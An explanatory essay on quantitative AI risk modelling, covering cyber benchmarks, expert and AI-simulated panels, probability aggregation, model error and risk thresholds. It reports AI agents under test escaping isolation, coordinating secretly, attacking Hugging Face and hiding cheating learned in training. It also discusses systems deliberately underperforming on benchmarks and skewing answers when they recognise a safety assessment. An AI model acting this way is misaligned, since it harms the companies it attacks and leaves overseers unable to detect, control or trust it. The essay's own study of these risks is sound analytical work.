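In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. By the autumn of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of those that Anthropic ran. At that pace, a lookup table won't stay useful for long, because it has no row above the hardest task. Once an AI system solves every task, the cyber models return their highest estimate, and they will return the same estimate for a successor that is far better at breaking into real networks.

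The benchmarks are most informative about a 2026 system when it fails them. A system that can't solve the tasks of medium difficulty probably gives skilled attackers little help with the technical steps, provided that the testers tried hard to get its best performance. An analyst can infer from a perfect score only that the system has passed the level at which the 2025 panels expected much more damage. The analyst can't use the score to determine how far past that level the system is, or which of two such systems is more dangerous.

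A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post about these risk models, raised the same problem. The commenter doubted that benchmark scores were very informative about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic. Jakub Krys, who worked on the cyber study, replied that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of the approach, and that experts had complained that some tasks had little to do with the step they were estimating. His team is working on adding other evidence, including cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI system must attack from beginning to end.

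The commenter also guessed that it would be better to describe the actual AI system to the experts and ask them directly about the outcome. That may well be more accurate for one system, but the panel would have to meet again for every release, which using benchmarks was meant to avoid.

The rest of the model goes out of date too. The baseline describes criminals and defences from the early 2020s, and the uplift estimates assume that defenders don't respond. Entering a 2026 score into a 2025 model gives an estimate for companies as they were in 2025.

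### Incidents, tests and experts

Incident records are the only source that covers everything at once, including what attackers choose to do and how victims respond. But they are incomplete, because criminals rarely describe their failures and companies can report only the attacks they detect. Suppose 100 attacks on a group of companies succeed and 2,000 fail, but the companies notice only 300 of the failures. The recorded success rate is 100 out of 400, or 25%, while the true rate is under 5%. The records are also too few and too vague to show what AI added to each step, so they are most useful for estimating the baseline and the damage from common attacks.

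Tests can measure an AI system before anyone misuses it, and testers can repeat them. The best test for this purpose is an uplift study, in which only half of the participants get the AI tool. It directly measures how much the tool changes a probability, whereas an expert must convert a benchmark score into a probability. But uplift studies are expensive, they apply only to systems that already exist, and nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for one.

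Experts know things that neither of the other sources contains. In the ransomware workshop, some pointed out that the hardest barrier to joining a ransomware gang isn't technical, which no benchmark would have revealed. The gang LockBit asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and an AI system that writes excellent malware can't remove that obstacle.

Experts can also answer questions about events that have never happened, but these answers are the hardest to check. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist estimated a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.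 These estimates summarize informed opinion, and there is no record of such epidemics that could show whether 1.5% should be 0.5% or 5%.

Estimates of this kind also depend on what the respondents have seen. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* describes a 2025 pilot survey about software that spreads by itself and destroys data. When respondents supposed that AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite methods of breaking in, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. They answered before Claude Mythos came out and might answer differently now.

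A larger panel helps with only some of these problems. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 experts, thirty times as many as in the ransomware study (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Adding experts makes the average depend less on who accepted the invitation, but it doesn't correct an error that most of the field shares.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that AI risk modellers rely on experts partly to make up for poor tests. They also note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without any data to start from. A sensible approach is to take the baseline from incidents, measure what AI changes with uplift studies where possible, and have experts estimate the remaining links. The analyst should label the source of each number, because once the numbers are multiplied together, the result doesn't show which were counted and which were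 guessed.

### Asking an AI system about AI risk

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that panels of AI-simulated experts could be cheap enough to use widely and fast enough to keep up with new threats, and that auditors could rerun them. An AI system can produce thousands of estimates in an afternoon, too many to ask of nine busy specialists.

Jackson and colleagues call the difficulty "epistemic circularity", because the tool used to measure the risk comes from the same technology as the thing being measured. The cyber study, for example, took its figure for present AI ability on Cybench from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also used that model to simulate the experts. In effect, the model estimated how useful a system with its own Cybench score would be to criminals.

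The answers still have some value. Nothing suggests that they were meant to make Claude look harmless, and they predicted an increase in seven scenarios. The more ordinary problem is that all five personas come from the same model. If its training data exaggerate how hard it is to recruit ransomware gangs, all five personas will too. The simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the human experts did, and an analyst who treats that agreement as confirmation will report too narrow a range.

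Murray and colleagues mostly checked whether the AI's estimates were consistent. For instance, they found that its uplift estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when it received equivalent scores from the two benchmarks. Estimates can pass this test even if they are all too high or too low by the same amount. They also found that the AI's estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts, which raises the question of how they compared with the other group's.

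The circularity of using AI systems to estimate AI risk is more serious for loss of control. An AI system that might resist its operators has a possible motive to underestimate how likely it is to do so, and one that recognises a safety assessment could adjust its answers. Asking another company's model would help against a motive that only one system has, but less against mistakes that models share. For cybercrime, a reasonable compromise is to let AI systems draft every estimate, then have human experts concentrate on the few factors that affect the total most. For loss of control, AI systems' estimates shouldn't count as independent evidence until someone has tested the systems on questions with known answers.

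### Carrying the ranges through the product

Each factor is uncertain, so its estimate should be a range, and so should the product. Multiplying all the lowest values together and all the highest values together usually gives far too wide a range, because the factors are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest.

Take six factors, each uncertain by a factor of two either way. The extremes of the product are 2⁶, or 64 times, above and below the central value. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 2^√6, or 5.5. If all six estimates share one cause of error, the full factor of 64 applies. (This is an approximation, since a probability can't exceed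 1.)

A simulation does the same job for ranges of any shape. In each round, the cyber team's computer picked one expert at random and drew every factor from that expert's ranges. If some experts were generally more worried than others, averaging their answers factor by factor would have made the expected total too low, as with the optimist and the pessimist in the permit example.

In their simulation, Murray and colleagues didn't let the number of attackers depend on the probability of success, although easier crimes presumably attract more criminals. They also asked experts how unsure they were about the *average* damage, not how bad the worst attack could be. They expect their method to underestimate risks in which rare disasters cause most of the harm, and recommend modelling those separately.

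For the human panel's ransomware estimates, the mean of the simulated totals was higher than three quarters of the totals because a minority of them were very high. Disagreement over whether the mean is the right number to report in such cases has caused a good deal of confusion about AI risk.

### Dissolving the Fermi paradox, and AI risk

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that the galaxy has so many stars yet shows no sign of other civilisations. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets and the chance that life begins on one. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that using a single best guess for each factor makes the lack of signs seem much more surprising than it is.

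In the simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", the number of civilisations per star is the product of nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. The product is one civilisation per billion stars, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100, and the chance that it has none is practically zero. If each factor could instead be anything between 0 and 0.2 with equal probability, its average is still 0.1 and the expected number of civilisations is still 100. But the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%, because a few very small factors can make the product tiny. The average stays at 100 because a minority of possible galaxies have many more civilisations than that.

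In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), the forum writer Froolow applied the idea to Carlsmith's six premises for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Froolow collected many people's probabilities for each premise instead of using one person's. A computer then repeatedly drew one answer for each premise and multiplied the six. Some of the products were very large, but most were small because a single sceptical answer is enough to make them so. Froolow summarised them by their geometric mean, 1.6%.

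The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. It is a natural way to find the middle of numbers that differ by orders of magnitude, but it isn't the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that the risk is either 0.1% or 30%, and that both are equally likely:

- The arithmetic mean is (0.1% + 30%) / 2, or about 15%.
- The geometric mean is √(0.001 × 0.30), or about 1.7%.

If there were 2,000 worlds, half of each kind, the safer thousand would have one catastrophe and the other thousand would have 300. That is 301 in all, or 15%. An insurer who charged premiums for a 1.7% risk would collect enough to cover 35 of the 301. Someone who has to decide how much to spend on prevention without knowing which kind of world they live in should use 15%.

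The geometric mean also gives inconsistent results when used as a probability. In the same example, the two estimates of the chance of *avoiding* a catastrophe are 99.9% and 70%, and their geometric mean is 83.6%. Adding the 1.7% chance of a catastrophe gives 85.3%, but the two should total 100%. And if a single survey respondent answers zero, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other answers.

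Froolow's estimate was low because of the choice of summary statistic, not because of the simulation. When a computer draws the factors independently, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the factors' arithmetic means, as it did for the nine factors in the alien example. The chance of one catastrophe depends only on that mean. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord could learn something new from the spread because they were asking for the chance that a whole galaxy is empty, which depends on how often the product is tiny.

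Something close to a geometric mean is easier to justify when combining different people's forecasts. If two people have studied the same question and their errors are like noise in a measurement, some forecasting researchers recommend averaging the logarithms of their odds, which avoids the missing 14.7%. For forecasts of 0.1% and 30%, this gives 2.0%. But if one forecaster is right about how the world works and the other is wrong, and nobody can tell which, the combined probability is still 15%.

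Froolow's distribution is also useful for deciding what to investigate. If most plausible worlds have a small risk and a few have a very large one, it is worth finding out which kind we live in, just as the company seeking five permits should find out what the minister thinks. In the two-world example, neither mean equals the risk in either world. A report should therefore give the arithmetic mean as the probability and show the spread next to it.

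### When the model itself may be wrong

Every draw in a simulation uses the same list of steps and combines them in the same way. If the analyst has overlooked a route to the outcome, it will be missing from all 10,000 draws, and the range will look no less precise. The simulation therefore shows only uncertainty about the parameters, and the analyst has to account for model error separately.

Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg explained how to allow for it in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which they wrote about arguments that particle accelerators couldn't destroy the Earth. Let *X* be the disaster and let *A* mean that the argument is sound. Then

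P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a model puts a risk at one in a million, that there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, and that the risk would be 0.1% if it were. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the analysts work for another year and reduce their own figure to one in a billion, the total only falls to about 10 in a million. They would do better to spend that year looking for mistakes in the argument. The same reasoning applies to the DNA match of 1 in 95 trillion and the risk of swapped samples.

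The correction matters most when the model's estimate is very small. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a forecast's list of steps is badly wrong, and that the outcome would then have a probability of 20%. The ten-step forecast of 0.4% for transformative AI by 2043 becomes 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.4%, six times as high. Under the same assumptions, Carlsmith's 5% for a catastrophe becomes 6.5%. Model error can also lower an estimate. If a model gives 60% and the probability would be 5% were the model wrong, a 10% chance of error reduces the estimate to 54.5%.

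Anyone can abuse the formula to make a far-fetched disaster look alarming by saying that the reassuring argument might be wrong and then choosing a high probability of disaster for that case. But the failure of an argument for safety doesn't show that disaster is likely. The probability for that case should be whatever a reasonable person would have believed before seeing the model, based on similar past cases or a direct estimate, and the analyst has to defend it like any other number.

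In the cyber models, the corresponding allowance is a "leak" term, a small extra probability for causes that the network doesn't contain. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They also describe an error that would affect all nine models. If the benchmark results understate what an AI system can do, because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately performed badly, every estimate that depends on those results will be too low. They expect that if the models included the probability of such a failure, it would outweigh every other parameter.

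## Testing the model and deciding what it may be used for

Some critics think that an estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity is entirely a guess, even if it allows for model error. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most thorough case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reissued the essay in October 2026, when such numbers were in the news. A month earlier, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

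### No past cases, no theory, no track record

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. For an event that has never happened, theory can sometimes take the place of past cases. Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to end civilisation would hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction through AI have neither past cases nor theory to support them. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

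That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and forecasters differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or below, and a quarter put it at 25% or above.

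Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on other questions can show which forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better.

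The calculation is right for that set-up, but a tester could choose a much better set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects their scores alike, and about 100,000 questions are enough. If the tester also keeps only the questions to which both gave a probability of 1% or less, about 1,000 are enough. A tester can therefore detect a habit of exaggerating rare events in fields that provide many such events, such as storms or bankruptcies. The point about past cases still holds, because a forecaster who is excellent at forecasting storms may be very poor at forecasting AI.

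Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify the number. This is a view about political legitimacy, and a reader can reject it and still accept what they write about forecasting.

Their objection is narrower than their essay's title may suggest. They object to using estimates of existential risk as a basis for public policy, but not to forecasts of AI milestones or economic effects. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a ransomware model whose baseline is drawn from police records. It does apply to a model of extinction, even one divided into six steps, because the last steps have no past cases, and neither does extinction itself.

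### The replies

Hickman (2024), who was working at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in words that others interpret differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible" and that suit a range of estimates, and Hickman asks what range they mean. A commenter under their essay added that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI would increase it. Both replies are sound, and a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to choose a policy.

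Hickman's evidence that forecasting works without clear past cases is weaker. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts were good, but the question resolved within eleven weeks, and invasions have many precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasters do well at geopolitics.

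Her most useful suggestion is that forecasters should state in advance how future events would change their minds. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are only an illustration, but they are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction after it gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Anyone can run this check on a forecaster's estimates without waiting for either event.

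Another commenter pointed out that every estimate of this kind is ambiguous. A low one might mean that the danger is small, or that the forecaster expects governments to prevent it. Astronomers can avoid this ambiguity by estimating the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and then estimating how much a deflection programme would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because developers make their systems more controllable as a normal part of making them useful. This is a reason to give governments two probabilities, the risk with a policy and the risk without it, rather than to dismiss probabilities as useless, as the commenter did. Unlike a single overall guess, a model with explicit steps lets an analyst estimate both by changing the steps that the policy affects.

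*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers, belief and plausibility. Suppose someone has seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star covers one face in six, so the belief is 1/6. The evidence against it covers two faces, so the plausibility is 1 − 2/6, or 4/6. Someone who extrapolated from the visible faces would give a probability of 1/3. Similarly, an expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence both for and against it, or almost none either way. In Lohn's example with almost no evidence, the belief is 0.1% and the plausibility is 99.7%.

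Reporting the gap is more honest than reporting 25% alone. But a minister setting a budget from a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% must still decide how much weight to give the gap between them, and that weight acts as a probability. Lohn himself thinks ordinary probabilities often suit cyber intrusions, which are common enough for statistics.

### How little a clean record proves

People often answer these estimates by pointing out that no AI catastrophe has happened. The value of such a record depends on the number of trials. If an event has a probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that a clean record allows, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

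(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the same 3/*n* rule that applied to reactor accidents.

| Trials without the event | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

An agent that passes 100 safety tests could therefore still fail about 3 times in 100. Under the exact formula, three years without a catastrophe are consistent with an annual risk of up to 63%. The rule also assumes that the trials are alike and resemble real use. A hundred rewordings of one test may count as only a few independent trials, and results from last year's models are weak evidence about next year's.

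Testing safeguards separately gets round this only by assuming that they fail independently. Suppose that three safeguards each pass 100 tests. Each may still fail up to 3% of the time, and multiplying the three rates gives a combined failure rate of up to 0.03³, or about 1 in 37,000. If the company had instead run 100 tests on all three together, it could claim only that the combined rate was at most 3%. The thousandfold difference comes entirely from the assumption of independence, which none of the tests checked.

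A clean record also does little to refute an alarming forecast. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that AI misalignment would disrupt ordinary life within a year at "maybe 20%" (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). If a reader finds that forecast and a rival forecast of 0.1% equally credible, then after a year without such disruption they should favour the rival by only 56 to 44, because Shlegeris also thought that outcome more likely than not.

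### Testing a model without a disaster

The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with flood records. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts COVID models, which used hospital data and could be checked against actual deaths, with figures for extinction risk, which can't be checked this way. Jackson and colleagues note that people have little reason to trust a model that hasn't been compared with outcomes, but the purpose of AI risk models is to prevent those outcomes. The 22 experts at their workshop didn't resolve this problem, but they suggested several partial tests.

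An analyst can check individual steps of the model. Suppose experts estimate that AI raises a novice's chance of breaking into a test network from 30% to 55%, an increase of 25 percentage points. Researchers then run an uplift study with 200 novices, 100 in each group. If 28 succeed without the AI tool and 50 with it, the measured increase is 22 percentage points, give or take 13. This result is precise enough to confirm that the tool helps and to rule out an estimate of 60 points, but not to distinguish 15 from 30. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the estimate with the study's results before putting those results into the model, because afterwards the two will agree automatically.

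Backtesting means running the model on a past period and comparing its result with the records. For example, an analyst could estimate ransomware losses in 2024 using only what was known at the end of 2023. But sources disagree widely about damage. If one source reports $30 million and another $300 million, a model that gives $60 million would pass, but so would almost any other model. The records also seldom show whether criminals used AI, so a backtest checks the baseline much better than the uplift from AI.

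Sensitivity analysis does not require data on outcomes. The analyst changes one input at a time and records how the result changes. If the model simply multiplies its factors, halving any factor halves the result, so a factor's influence depends only on how uncertain it is. Suppose three factors have best guesses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, and plausible ranges of 0.4–0.6, 0.1–0.4 and 0.0001–0.1. The first range can change the product by a factor of 1.5, the second by a factor of 4, and the third by a factor of 1,000. More work on the first two would help little until someone narrows the third. If the most influential factor stays the same whichever experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent, though it may still be wrong.

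Analysts can also build several models of the same risk. Between 2017 and 2021, several nuclear organisations separately modelled the digital controls of one simplified plant and compared their results. Weather forecasters also weight each model by how well it has predicted past weather. There are too few outcomes to weight AI risk models this way, so for now analysts can only look at where the models agree. Jackson and colleagues think agreement should raise confidence and disagreement shows which assumptions matter. This holds only for models with different sources, because two models that take their uplift from the same benchmark and the same nine experts will agree even if those experts are wrong.

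People will also be able to score forecasts of smaller harms, because those harms may actually occur. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

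Accurate forecasts of smaller losses from AI would show that forecasters can predict such losses, but not that they can predict a takeover by AI. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because both do damage by the same physics, while a billion-pound fraud and a takeover by AI share perhaps the first few steps. Nobody has found a law connecting their frequencies.

### Precursors

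A precursor is an incident that completes some of the steps to a disaster but not all of them. The NRC scores precursors at American reactors. When equipment has been out of order, NRC staff calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage, and they count it as a precursor if the increase was at least one in a million. The NRC list for 2024 includes an oil leak in an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant, which engineers traced to a failed gasket.

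Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 reactor-years produce 20 precursors that each left a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, and one that left a 1 in 50 chance. The probabilities add up to 0.022, which gives a rate of about one core-damage accident in 45,000 reactor-years. The single worst precursor accounts for about 90% of that rate. The regulator can estimate the rate from these 21 real events, without any core damage having occurred, only because its PRA models can estimate the probability of the remaining steps that would have led to it.

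AI developers had their own precursor in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face informed it, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

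The table compares the incident with the steps of a simple loss-of-control model.

| Step | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents use forbidden means to complete a task | Happened |
| They get out of an isolated environment | Happened, though the environment was poorly secured |
| They coordinate with one another | Happened |
| The developer fails to notice | Happened, until the victim reported it |
| They pursue an aim that outlasts the task | No sign of it; METR thought the attack was mainly about how the test was scored |
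| They keep control of resources after discovery | No sign of it |
| The harm reaches catastrophic scale | Did not happen |

After the July incident, it is no longer reasonable to give the first four steps a very low joint probability for agents under test. But to estimate that probability, an analyst would need to know how many comparable tests ran without trouble. The 700 agents don't count as 700 independent trials, because they shared a message board and an environment. The three reactors that one tsunami disabled at Fukushima weren't independent either. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr summarised in Greek, so the July incident was not isolated.

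The main dispute is how far the first four steps carry over to ordinary use. An article in the Breakthrough Journal emphasises that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that protect its commercial products, set impossible tasks and allowed almost unlimited computing. It compares such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something breaks. An analyst who copied the July result into a model of commercial agents would therefore exaggerate the risk.

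However, two details in the article weaken this reassurance. The agents had learned to cheat and hide it during *training*, where undetected cheating earned rewards, so other models trained the same way may have learned it too. The test conditions also don't easily explain the failure to notice, because a company that removes safeguards has more reason to watch closely.

Readers who agree on every fact about the break-in can still draw different conclusions from it, depending on how surprising they think it would have been in a world where AI is easy to control. A reader who gave a 2% chance to a later catastrophe should raise that estimate to about 9% if they think the break-in was five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. If they think it was only 1.25 times as likely, because agents under those conditions would misbehave in either world, the estimate should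 rise to 2.5%.

An analyst can't finish the calculation the way the NRC does, because the steps that remained after the break-in were the last three in the table, and there are no records for those. When a generator fails, the remaining steps to a melted core involve pumps and operators with long records. Analysts learned most from the incident about the steps they could already test, and the others remained almost as uncertain as before.

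### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasts of AI's capabilities have been tested more rigorously than forecasts of the damage it will cause, because the dates for many capability forecasts have already passed. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for specific predictions and later scores them. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

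Some well-known sceptics did worse than the institute's panel. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* accuses the psychologist Pinker of having doubted, at every new generation of models since 2019, that AI would become more intelligent. An opponent selected those statements, so they aren't a fair sample of anyone's record, but they err in the same direction as the panel.

The errors concern speed, and they don't show that forecasts of danger are also too low. Even on speed, benchmarks can be misleading. In 2024 Metaculus users put the chance of human–machine intelligence parity before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition, which required AI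 to beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century.

The 0.4% forecast for transformative AI by 2043 and its ten steps remain unresolved. In September 2026, OpenAI's president hinted that the company's newest model might mark the start of the age of AGI, Insider.gr reports. But the forecast's definition also requires the AI to do physical work cheaply, and no system on sale comes close.

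The most visible news has been about the step on delays caused by AI itself. OpenAI withheld a model over safety concerns in the autumn of 2026, and the head of Anthropic called for slower development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 90% chance that such delays would not push the outcome past 2043. A pause of a few months is little evidence against that estimate, because 17 years remain.

Fast progress most directly affects the probability of the first step, inventing the algorithms. Raising that probability from 60% to 90% would raise the overall probability only from 0.4% to 0.6%. The overall probability would rise much more if the same progress also made low running costs and faster learning more likely, which is plausible. Most of the steps can't be scored yet. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so if the first step fails, the other nine forecasts can't be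 scored at all.

### Matching the use to the evidence

Whether a model is good enough depends on its intended use. Jackson and colleagues give the example of two models that produce different estimates of the yearly damage from an attack but both rank safeguard A as more helpful than B, and B as more helpful than C. A company that can afford only one safeguard should buy A, even if both damage estimates are wrong.

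| Use | What has to be right | Evidence that may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to investigate | The list of steps, and which are most uncertain | Sensitivity analysis |
| Ranking safeguards | The order of their effects | Several models with different sources that agree on the order |
| Setting a security budget | The total, within a factor of a few | A backtested baseline, and trials of the main uplift estimates |
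| Showing that risk is below a limit | The highest plausible total, omitted routes included | All of the above, and an argument that nothing large is missing |

The last use is far more demanding than the others because every risk model leaves something out. The workshop's experts suggested that many current AI risk models in effect give lower bounds, since each covers only a few of the many possible scenarios. Suppose the limit is 1% a year and a model's nine scenarios add up to 0.3%. The risk is acceptable only if the missing scenarios add up to less than 0.7%, which the model can't establish. If the nine scenarios added up to 2%, the risk would be too high regardless of the missing ones.

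An incomplete model can justify stopping a release more easily than permitting one, because the scenarios it omits would only add to its total. This holds only if the estimates it includes aren't too high. If a model omits scenarios that account for half the risk but overestimates the rest fivefold, its total is 2.5 times the true risk and can't be used as a lower bound.

Uncertainty in the numbers causes the same asymmetry. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the estimate is 1 in 50,000, the estimated risk is a fifth of the limit. But if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true risk may be 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. To show that the risk is within the limit, the developer has to report the high end of the range rather than the central estimate.

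When analysts use the model to rank safeguards, one that blocks only the routes in the model will look better than one, such as removing an agent's internet access, that also blocks routes nobody thought of. Analysts should therefore ask whether each safeguard would still work if the attack took an unexpected form.

Even an accurate forecast may not help with the decision at hand. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether mainframes or laptops would supply it, which was what the company needed to know. Someone who asks for a p(doom) figure should likewise be able to name the decision that would change if the figure were 2% instead of 20%.

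### Thresholds and the European Code

Under risk management standards, organisations choose their criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before they analyse the risk, as Ziosi and colleagues describe. The order matters because a developer who already knows the estimate can set the limit just above it.

AI developers mostly set limits based on what a model can do. A typical company framework calls for stronger protections once a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues think such phrases identify the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. California's law on advanced AI is more specific about severity and covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But it doesn't set a yearly probability above which such a risk becomes unacceptable, so even a developer with a perfect risk model couldn't determine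 whether a risk was acceptable under the law.

The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can use it to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Under Measure 3.3, signatories commit to *model* each systemic risk using "state of the art" methods, which the Code doesn't define. They start from the scenarios they have already worked out and the evidence they have gathered. Under a separate measure, they *estimate* the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be a number, a band or a verbal rating such as "moderate", so the Code doesn't oblige anyone to publish a single probability of catastrophe.

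That leaves developers a lot of freedom. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most existing standards for AI risk date from before general-purpose models. A developer could satisfy the wording with a careful bow-tie diagram and a verbal rating, or with a simulation of 10,000 draws whose inputs are all guesses. The diagram might be more defensible, even though the simulation would look more rigorous.

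Much therefore depends on who checks the work. Some experts at the workshop wanted developers to build at least the baseline models, since they know their systems best. They wanted outsiders with independent information to challenge those models. The experts also warned against letting the same organisation advise a developer on its model and later audit it. They suggested sharing a model's structure more widely than its numbers, because detailed figures for each step of an attack could help an attacker.

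A model also needs a list of its assumptions, with the evidence for each, so that people can tell when one is no longer true. The experts generally preferred to update a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack, rather than only on a fixed timetable. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been a reason to update any model built on the assumption that a developer would notice 700 of its own agents attacking another company.
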